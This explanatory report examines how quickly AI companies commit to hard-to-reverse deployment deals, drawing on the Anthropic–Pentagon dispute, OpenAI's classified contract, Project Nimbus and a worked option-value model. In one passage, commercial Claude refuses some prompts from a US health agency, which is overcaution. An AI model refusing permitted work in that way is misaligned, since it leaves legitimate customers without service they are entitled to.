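# How fast AI companies commit to deployment deals that are hard to reverse, and what slows them

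## How a deployment deal is made and who takes part

A deployment deal is a contract under which an artificial intelligence (AI) company makes its models available to a customer or partner. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most customers accept standard terms. Armed forces, governments and large online platforms often negotiate their own terms, which set out how they may use the model and which safeguards stay on. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office of the Pentagon (the US defence department, which the current administration calls the Department of War) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

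Some of these deals are hard to reverse, meaning that undoing them is costly or impossible, and companies have had to negotiate them within a few days. It therefore matters how long a company takes to decide whether to sign, and whether anyone inside the company can stop it from signing.

### The stages of a deal

A deal begins when a customer approaches the AI company with a task in mind, or when the company's sales staff approach a customer with a product to sell. The two sides negotiate and trade drafts. Once the people in charge accept the main terms, they have an agreement in principle, which means both sides expect to sign but usually neither is legally bound yet. They then announce the deal publicly, sign the contract and reach the technical go-live, when the customer's staff can first use the model on their own systems. The two sides may amend the contract for as long as it runs.

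Real deals do not always follow this order. On 28 May 2025 Pavel Durov, head of the messaging service Telegram, announced a one-year deal to bring xAI's chatbot Grok to the app's users. He said Telegram would receive $300 million in cash and equity, plus half the revenue from subscriptions sold there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Durov Says Telegram Has xAI Deal, Musk Says Nothing's Signed* (2025). Hours later Elon Musk of xAI replied that "no deal has been signed". Durov then explained that the two had agreed in principle with "formalities pending", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Durov announces Telegram's partnership with Musk's xAI*. Dating this deal by its announcement would therefore place it before the parties had signed anything.

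A customer can also start using a model before the award is made. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, contains the fullest public chronology of one company's dealings with a military customer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The $200 million award followed in July 2025. By then Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

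The same chronology shows that negotiations can last for months and continue after a deadline has passed. In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Between 4 December and 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft clauses. At a meeting on 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label that shut it out of defence work. Yet on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new wording and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

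Companies can make a large commitment by amending a smaller contract, so amendments deserve as much attention as first contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". According to Senator Warren's office, that forced AI companies to renegotiate contracts they already had. OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks was an update to its 2025 prototype contract. The parties soon changed that agreement too. Axios' *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, reported that they had agreed on the new wording but had not formally signed it.

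### Measuring speed

Deals have many possible start and end dates, so speed here means the time from first serious contact to public commitment. First serious contact is the earliest dated exchange in which both sides discuss terms for a particular use; a sales call does not count. Public commitment is the first day on which one party publicly says a deal exists and the other does not deny it. Durov's post was not a public commitment under this definition.

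Research on company takeovers measures the length of negotiations in a similar way. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Inside the Black Box of Private Merger Negotiations* (2019), Tingting Liu and Micah Officer describe reconstructing 1,324 acquisitions from securities filings. The private phase, from the start of the deal to the public announcement, averaged 134 days when the target negotiated without an auction and 199 days when it held one. Bidders changed their price during private talks in well over 80 percent of the deals, but after the announcement in only 11 percent. If AI contracts follow the same pattern, most of the bargaining is over by the time outsiders hear of the deal, which is a good reason to stop measuring at that point. The comparison is loose, because researchers can track the price of a takeover bid, while the contested part of a deployment deal is often a clause about permitted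 use.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, counts differently. Its *Defense Contracts* (2024) measured the days from solicitation (the formal call for offers) to signature. In fiscal year 2022 the median was 255 days for Pentagon awards of $50 million or more and 29 days for awards between $250,000 and $50 million. GAO calls the longer period that includes planning "contract award time". GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2018) found that the Pentagon had no common baseline, because the Air Force started counting at the solicitation while the Army, the Navy and the Defense Logistics Agency started at other points. An article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108* adds that the solicitation date is of little use where a general call for offers stays open for long periods, since one supplier may respond after a day and another after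 a year. The article proposes recording the date on which the first proposal arrives, which is close to first serious contact.

The 255-day median is a weak comparison for the AI awards, because GAO's list of covered contract types does not include other transaction agreements, a flexible form of contract outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. The independent journalist Jack Poulson reports that the 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic took that form, and that such agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Pentagon does not track information that decision-makers would need to judge whether the agreements work as intended.

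Measuring from first contact to public commitment leaves out a lot. A company may have spent a year deciding whether to enter a market before anyone called, or may negotiate quickly because it already knows the customer well. Failed talks and unannounced deals drop out of the sample because neither ends in a public commitment. Elapsed time is also a crude measure of how carefully a company decided. Three months of emails between two principals can involve less internal scrutiny than one week in which the right people test the model for the proposed use.

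### Who takes part, and with what power

On the company's side, the chief executive often negotiates in person, as Amodei did. Sales and government teams find the customer and maintain the relationship, and companies hire for these teams from the customer's staff. Caroline Zier, OpenAI's lead for national security strategic initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lawyers draft the clauses. Policy staff deal with officials and with the company's usage rules; Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, was at the February meeting with Hegseth. A safety team tests what the models can do and how they fail. The board of directors oversees the chief executive and can reserve some decisions for itself. Investors have money at stake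 but usually don't take part in the talks.

The customer is rarely one person either. In the Anthropic case, it included the secretary, an under secretary and the Pentagon's attorneys, and cloud providers and a prime contractor were intermediaries between Anthropic and the people who used Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California names only Amodei and Heck on Anthropic's side of the negotiation. It doesn't describe the board or the safety team taking part, but this is weak evidence that they didn't, because the lawsuit did not depend on whether they had.

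Someone can take part in a deal without being able to stop it. Suppose a company wants to sell its model to a customs agency, which would use it to pick out travellers for questioning. The agency wants a signature by Friday. The company's head of safety thinks the model needs two more weeks of testing on that task.

- With a right to **consultation**, she gives her view, and the chief executive may sign on Friday anyway.
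- If the contract needs her **sign-off**, nobody may sign until she approves. Her silence holds up the deal as surely as her refusal.
- With a **veto**, she can stop the deal, but she has to act. If she says nothing by Friday, it goes ahead.
- If the company owes her only **notification**, she hears about the contract on Monday.

A short deadline affects these powers differently. People who are consulted have less time to form a useful view, and people with a veto have less time to use it. If the deal needs sign-off, the customer has to wait for it, at least on paper.

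The law that Hegseth used against Anthropic separates several of these steps. Before excluding a supplier from sensitive systems as a supply chain risk, the secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The officials and committees have no veto, but others can check the secretary's written reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record showing that the Pentagon had considered less intrusive measures, and in August 2026 it ruled the designation unlawful.

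Confusion between these powers also fed the dispute. Anthropic wanted to keep two red lines, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare on any terms. Hegseth objected that no vendor would hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. Michael wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he meant a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to a red line. A contractual limit on use, agreed beforehand, is different from the power to approve live operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policies.

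### Releasing a model and contracting to supply it

Deciding to release a model is different from deciding to supply it to a particular customer for a particular use, though the two are easy to confuse. Before release, the company tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, then decides whether to sell it. It can approve a model for release as a general assistant and later contract to supply it to a customer whose use the reviewers never considered.

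Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans ordinary users from designing weapons or using its models for battlefield management. But it lets the company sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions" to those customers' missions and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. For those customers, the contract rather than the model's release determines the permitted uses.

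The differences can be large. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The limits on military use are "purely contractual." Anthropic cannot enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon does with the model.

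Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Such tests can establish that the model meets the buyer's needs, but they cannot replace the supplier's own judgement about whether to take on the work.

The mismatch can also run the other way. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to adapt the service to the agency's mission. Companies can make the two decisions separately. OpenAI had long sold its models to the public, but it writes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had earlier held back from a classified contract because its safeguards were not ready.

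### How far to trust the evidence

Little of this decision-making happens in public, and the available sources vary in quality. Court records are the most reliable. Anthropic and the Pentagon could each contest the other's account, and the judge noted which facts neither side disputed. But parties file what helps their case, and a court addresses only the questions before it.

Contracts obtained under freedom-of-information law should be better evidence still because they contain the actual terms, but it can be hard to tell whether a released document is the final version. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. One document included a requirement for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked only for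 final contracts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days later said that the document was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the wording. The document is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted. Freedom-of-information law also covers only public bodies, so it would not produce documents about a deal like Telegram's with xAI.

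Published policies and company statements reliably show what a company wants to be held to, but they can be less exact than the contract. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that its Pentagon contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", as Broadband Breakfast reported. The clause OpenAI published in February forbids independent direction of such weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That ban is narrower than the one described in July, unless a later amendment broadened it. Outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI chose which clauses to publish and did not respond when The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language.

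Press accounts from unnamed sources get closest to the deliberation, but those sources usually have an interest in the outcome. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic, or advising Amodei, believed a deal had been "within inches". The same people were pressing both sides to reopen talks. Their account still deserves some weight because Michael's email of 4 March, made public in a court filing, also suggests that a deal was close.

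Giving up a job to speak out is better evidence of sincerity than of knowledge about how a deal was made. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI in March 2026 and wrote that the company had announced its Pentagon deal "without the guardrails defined", calling this "a governance concern first and foremost", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). Early coverage described Kalinowski as the head of hardware and robotics, but The Decoder (2026) later corrected its story to say that other people led the robotics and consumer hardware divisions. Neither job would by itself give someone a part in negotiating a military contract, and how much Kalinowski saw of the negotiation is unknown.

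## What makes a deal hard to reverse

A hurried decision does less damage if the company can undo it later. In his letter to shareholders for 2015, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos compared irreversible decisions to one-way doors and said companies should make them slowly, after consulting widely. He wrote that most decisions are reversible, like two-way doors, and that a few people with good judgement should make them fast. He worried that large companies put reversible decisions through the slow process and stop experimenting.

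Deployment deals are rarely fully reversible or fully irreversible. An AI company can nearly always stop serving a customer somehow, but with some difficulty. How much depends on what the contract allows, where the model runs, how much the customer has built on it, how much money is at stake and what rival suppliers have accepted in the meantime. A deal can be easy to leave in one of these respects and very hard in another.

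### Contract terms

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. An investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian drew on people familiar with the negotiations and on leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, according to The Wire. The terms reportedly bar both companies from restricting how Israeli agencies, security services and military units use their cloud services. The companies cannot suspend or withdraw access even if Israel breaks their terms of service, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations, which leaves open whether they accepted the ban on suspension.

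A supplier normally enforces its usage policy by threatening to stop serving the customer. If the contract removes its right to cut the customer off, the supplier can still object to a use, sue or decline to renew, but it can end service early only by breaking the contract and accepting the consequences.

A public document supports part of the leaked account. The Intercept (2024) found a 63-page overview of Nimbus on the Israeli government's contracting portal. According to the overview, Israel had adjusted the suppliers' service agreements, and the adjusted versions were "the only terms that shall apply", so Google's standard terms do not govern the contract. The Intercept thought this was hard to reconcile with Google's suggestion that it kept authority over how Israel used its services. The evidence for the ban on suspension itself is the leaked documents.

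Israel asked for these controls because it expected lawsuits over its use of the technology in Gaza and the occupied West Bank, according to The Wire. It foresaw why its suppliers might want to leave and negotiated terms to cover that before anyone was under pressure to act. A supplier can likewise negotiate the right to leave in advance. OpenAI says it could end its Pentagon contract if the government broke the terms.

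Limits on a provider's right to suspend service matter most when a disputed use comes to light years after the deal is signed. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition and to analyze images of Palestinians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. If the Nimbus contract covers that storage, Amazon could not cut it off under the reported terms, even if the company decided that the military had broken Amazon's rules.

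### Where the model runs

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer by disabling their account. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run the model. The company cannot recall the copies, which OpenAI gave as a reason in 2025 for delaying the release of an open-weight model. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the company cannot cut off someone who ignores it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this, but the company could do little more than call the use unauthorised.

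Military deals often fall between these two cases. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Palantir, a defence contractor, hosts Claude inside secure military networks. An AI company that wants to withdraw from such a network depends on the host and the customer to remove the model. It can also refuse to supply new versions, which is slow but may work better than it sounds, because an AI model can fall behind its competitors within months.

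The parties settle how the model will be deployed before they sign, and changing this later is difficult. A company that expects to doubt a customer can insist on running the model itself, which makes it easier to leave the deal whatever the contract says about termination. But customers with classified work have strong security reasons to refuse.

### Customer dependence

The removal of Claude from the US government in 2026 gives a rough measure of how quickly a customer comes to depend on a model. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology. His post, which Fortune (2026) quoted, also allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". PBS reported that most agencies had to stop at once and that the Pentagon got six months because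 the technology was already embedded in its platforms, but FedScoop wrote that agencies in general had six months.

Many civilian agencies needed only days to drop Anthropic. The State Department switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. On the Monday after the order, the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that it and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were ending all use of Anthropic's products. The Treasury, NASA, the Office of Personnel Management and the International Trade Administration told FedScoop that they had stopped using them or planned to.

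The Pentagon was much slower. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in military operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). On 10 September Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had therefore missed its own deadline of 27 August, six months after Trump's order. Michael also said that work on Maven, a military intelligence system that Palantir supplies, had moved "months ago". As a party to the dispute, he had reason to describe the migration as smooth.

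Replacing the model took up little of this time. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". The work around the model was slower, because staff had to disconnect each integration separately and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes months. Users had also learned where Claude tended to go wrong, and Kahn worried that they would keep checking for those mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

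The military's use of Claude was also fairly limited. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent acting on its own, and said it had no connection to weapons. A customer that had handed whole tasks to AI agents would probably have taken longer to stop using them.

A customer's dependence also makes it hard for the supplier to leave. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that on the day of Trump's order, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would continue to provide services to the department. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that he set a six-month period for the company to hand over to another provider. Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not comply. So even a customer that had decided to expel its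 supplier would not let it leave at once. If Anthropic had chosen to leave, it would have faced the same practical problems and a customer with less reason to cooperate.

Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, which should make it easier for any one of them to leave without disrupting military work, and for the Pentagon to drop any that insists on limits.

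### Money

Two kinds of promise can make a deal expensive to leave. In a minimum purchase, the buyer agrees to pay for a certain amount even if it uses less, and the seller often builds or reserves capacity in return. In an exclusivity agreement, one side agrees not to deal with the other's competitors. The AI company can make or receive either promise.

OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft included both a purchase commitment and an exclusivity requirement. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Products that OpenAI developed with third parties and sold through its API had to run on Azure, but OpenAI could offer the API to US national security customers on any cloud. An exclusive contract with one partner can therefore restrict later deals with different kinds of customers.

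The Pentagon's 2025 awards look much less binding. Each was worth "up to" $200 million, a ceiling that didn't guarantee the supplier any particular amount. The deal that Telegram announced with xAI would have been more binding. Telegram expected $300 million in cash and equity for a one-year arrangement. If xAI had signed, paid at the start, and then seen the partnership go badly in the second month, it would have had trouble getting that money back. Companies seldom publish their commercial terms, so it is unknown how often deployment deals include minimum purchases.

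Leaving a government contract can also cost a supplier more than the contract is worth, because the government could take away other business too. When Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, he wrote that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Anthropic therefore stood to lose its business with every military contractor over an award worth at most $200 million. One court found the designation unlawful in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

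### Precedent for rivals' terms

The terms a company accepts can outlast its contract. Once one supplier has agreed to a clause, the customer knows that suppliers will accept it and can ask the next one for the same. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Scientific American, the company first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance much like those Anthropic had wanted after a backlash from its staff and the public. Even with those changes, the Pentagon had still found a replacement within a day, which weakens the position of any supplier that later threatens to refuse.

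Nimbus may have worked in a similar way. Microsoft also bid for that contract. The Guardian cited unnamed people familiar with the negotiations who said Microsoft's bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. If they are right, Israel learned that two of the largest cloud companies would accept terms that a third had refused.

Precedent can also help suppliers, because a company that wins a limit on surveillance gives its competitors wording to ask for. But the evidence for either effect is mostly indirect. Negotiators rarely publish the arguments they used, and a customer may demand the same terms from everyone simply because its leaders ordered it to, as Hegseth did in January 2026.

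### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services it supplied to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. This took months, even though Microsoft was in about as good a position to withdraw as a supplier could hope for. Its standard terms banned the use of its technology for mass surveillance, and the services ran on its own cloud.

In February 2025, the Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products, according to The New Arab. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that the military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, its vice chair and president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some subscriptions, including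 cloud storage and AI services. That was seven weeks after The Guardian's article and about seven months after the Associated Press investigation.

Much of the difficulty was finding out what the customer was doing. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft does not look at customers' content in this kind of investigation. It searched its own records instead, including financial statements, emails and internal messages. These supported parts of The Guardian's report, showing how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get. A contractual right to suspend the customer would have been of little use if nobody outside the company had spoken to journalists.

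Employee protests against the company's work with Israel may also have influenced the decision. The New Arab reported that a dozen employees had been fired or arrested. Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject but did not say that the protests had influenced the decision.

Microsoft's reversal was partial: it disabled specified services to one unit but kept its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of The Guardian's article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's request for comment. If the plan went ahead, the data went to a company whose Nimbus contract reportedly forbids it from disabling services as Microsoft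 did.

Microsoft's withdrawal therefore did not end the surveillance. Other suppliers would find it harder even to withdraw, because journalists are less likely to find out what a model is doing on a classified network, and the supplier may have no usage records to search. Anthropic, for example, could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

### The option value of waiting

If leaving a deal is expensive, a company has more reason to delay signing until it knows more. Economists call the benefit of waiting "option value" and can calculate it.

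In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a piece of wild land that a planner could develop now or later. Development can't be undone, but a planner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year. If people will know more by then about what the wild land is worth, a planner who develops whenever today's expected benefits exceed today's expected costs will develop too often, because developing gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that chance "quasi-option value". It exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

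Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected income from building now is worth $2,200, which leaves an expected profit of $600. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit in today's money is $773. Building now would therefore lose the firm $173 of value, even though a textbook rule would favor it because the expected profit is positive.

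Waiting is valuable in this way only if the decision is at least partly irreversible, its outcome is uncertain, and the firm is free to choose when to act. Dixit and Pindyck recognised that competition can remove that freedom, because a rival may move first.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company is considering a deployment deal. With probability 0.6 the deal is good and brings the company a gain of 100. With probability 0.4 it is bad, perhaps because the customer uses the model for something the company finds unacceptable, and the company loses 120. Signing now is worth

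0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

The result is positive, so a company that looked no further would sign. Now suppose that a delay would reveal which case holds but would cut the gain from a good deal to 90, because the customer starts paying later. The company would sign only if the deal turned out to be good, and waiting would be worth

0.6 × 90 = 54.

The delay costs the company 6 on average in lost income and saves it 48 in avoided losses.

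But the customer may not wait. Let *q* be the probability that a rival takes the deal during the delay, and suppose the company then gets nothing. Waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 54, which is more than 12 as long as *q* is below about 0.78, so the company should wait even if it thinks it is more likely than not to lose the deal.

This changes if the company can get out. Suppose that it can sign now, discover that the deal is bad and leave at a total cost of 20. Signing now is then worth

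0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52.

Waiting is still worth 54 if no rival appears, but it is now the better choice only while *q* is below about 0.04. The table gives the result for other losses.

| Loss if the deal is bad | Value of signing now | Waiting wins while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (no exit) | 12 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 28 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 52 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 54 | 0 |

Easier exit and longer delay both protect a company from being stuck in a bad deal, so the more it has of one, the less it needs of the other. A company facing a Friday deadline may gain more by bargaining for the right to switch the service off than for two more weeks to decide. If the customer refuses both, the first row of the table applies, and the company should be willing to lose the deal.

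But an exit clause gives a company much less protection than it appears to if the company can't see what the customer does. Microsoft had the right and the means to suspend its customer, but needed outsiders to tell it that there was a reason. Suppose the company in the example notices a bad use only half the time. It then loses 20 in half of the bad cases and 120 in the other half, or 70 on average. Signing now is worth 32, and waiting is better while *q* is below about 0.41.

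Leaving a deal also gets harder with time. A customer that could easily replace a model in the first month may need half a year once its staff have built their work around it. A right to leave is therefore most useful early on, so a company relying on one should review the deal before the customer depends on the model.

### Limits of the calculation

The example assumes that waiting reveals the truth, which it may not. If the company learns nothing during the delay and signs anyway, it takes the same risk for a smaller payoff, and waiting is worth 6, compared with 12 for signing now. If it instead runs a test that is wrong one time in four and signs only when the result is favourable, waiting is worth 28.5 and beats signing now while *q* is below about 0.58. Once the test is wrong more than about 41 percent of the time, signing now is better even if no rival is interested.

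Whether a company learns anything by delaying a deal depends on what makes the deal risky. Two weeks of testing can show how often a model misidentifies travellers at a border, but it reveals much less about what a government will want from the same model three years later. The company learns about that kind of risk mainly by supplying the customer and watching what it does, which favours a small trial that is easy to end over a longer wait.

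The company also has to guess *q*, and its best source is usually the customer, who benefits from making competitors sound eager. A company that believes every warning about competitors will never wait, though the threat was real in February 2026, when OpenAI took up the Pentagon's classified work within hours.

A more serious objection is that the company counts only its own gains and losses. Suppose that a bad deal also does 150 of harm to other people, such as those under surveillance. The company still values signing now at 12, but the value is −48 when everyone is counted. An easy exit may not help the people harmed, because much of the harm can happen before the company leaves. If all of it does, signing now with an exit cost of 20 is worth 52 to the company and −8 once the harm to others is included. An easy exit is then a good substitute for delay for the company, but a poor one for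 the people affected. It could even encourage companies to sign deals they would otherwise have examined more closely. A good deal may also benefit other people, and the company leaves that out too.

Competition complicates this objection. If a rival would supply the same service on the same terms, the harm happens whether or not the first company signs, as may have happened when the Israeli unit moved its recordings. A company can use this to justify taking the deal itself and trying to improve the terms. But if its rivals reason the same way, the customer gets its terms even if every supplier would have preferred to refuse them.

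## How fast known deals were made

The fastest well-documented deployment deal is OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, which the company announced on 27 February 2026. Outsiders can follow this deal almost day by day because staff leaked internal messages, the chief executive answered questions in public, and journalists interviewed people on both sides. For most other deals, outsiders know little more than the announcement date.

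### OpenAI and the Pentagon, day by day

OpenAI was already a Pentagon supplier. In a document that OpenAI and the Pentagon signed on 6 February 2026, obtained by The Intercept, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of its 2025 prototype contract. ChatGPT was also available on the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The classified systems used Anthropic's Claude.

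On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to drop its restrictions on military use. On Wednesday, Michael, who was handling the talks with Anthropic, spoke by phone with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within a day they had drafted a rough framework for a deal, according to Frenkel, Metz and Barnes's New York Times article *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, which draws on interviews with a dozen people who knew about the negotiations.

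Reports differ on who called whom. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* says Altman called Michael, but it was summarising the Times, which wrote only that Altman "got on a call". Michael later told The New Yorker, "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump." Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising The New Yorker's investigation, dates Michael's approach to at least two days before Anthropic's blacklisting. Michael was on the call, so his version is probably right, which would mean that the Pentagon, as the customer, set the pace from the start.

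On Thursday evening Altman told OpenAI's staff, in a memo obtained by Axios, that he shared Anthropic's red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and that OpenAI would see whether it could reach a deal that fitted its principles. He had held some meetings about it and would hold more on Friday "with our safety teams before we decide what to do". If the Times has the sequence right, a rough framework already existed by then.

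On Friday morning Altman told CNBC, "I'm not sure where this is going to go", according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). At 3:47 p.m. Trump published his order against Anthropic. Just afterwards, Altman told an all-staff meeting at OpenAI that a potential agreement was emerging, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). At 5:14 p.m., minutes after the deadline, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. At 10 p.m. Altman was on the phone with Michael again, settling the last details, and he then announced the deal on X. OpenAI signed the agreement the same day, according to The Intercept. Employees who first heard of a possible deal at the staff meeting therefore had about six hours before the company committed to it.

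OpenAI published extracts from the contract on Saturday 28 February, and that night Altman took questions about it on X. On Monday 2 March the company announced new wording on surveillance. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed to the wording but had not formally signed it. Altman held another staff meeting on Tuesday. Kalinowski, the hardware specialist who called the announcement "a governance concern", resigned on Saturday 7 March.

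### Why two days were enough

The deal was announced on Friday, two days after Wednesday's call, but talks had begun earlier. *OpenAI said 'Yes' where Anthropic said 'No'* (Panda, 2026) reports that Altman told questioners on X that the conversation had been going on for a long time, that OpenAI had turned down earlier classified deals, and that "things shifted into high gear" that week. Axios' sources also described talks that had accelerated. Outsiders can't tell how long the deal took in total, because no public source dates the first serious contact about classified work.

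OpenAI had also done some of the preparation. It says it stayed out of classified work at first because its safeguards were not ready, and that it had been working on them since. By February it had a plan to run its models only in the cloud, behind filters that it would operate and update itself, with security-cleared engineers and safety researchers monitoring their use. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it had been selling to federal agencies since 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot for government. Several of its negotiators had worked for the customer, including Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, who had been chief of staff to the secretary of the Army.

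OpenAI lacked the security accreditation to run on the classified systems where the Pentagon used Claude, according to Hvylya. The only source for this is a second-hand summary, but it is plausible, since Anthropic had needed 18 months of vetting for its own facility clearance. A partner could supply part of what OpenAI lacked, and on the same Friday OpenAI announced a $50 billion deal with Amazon that would make its technology available through Amazon Web Services, which the Pentagon relies on heavily.

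OpenAI's models lacked accreditation for those systems. If that meant they could not yet run there, signing on Friday night did not get them to military users any sooner than signing a week later would have, unless accreditation had to wait for a contract. The Pentagon had also given itself six months to stop using Claude. The pressure to finish that night came mostly from the public fight with Anthropic.

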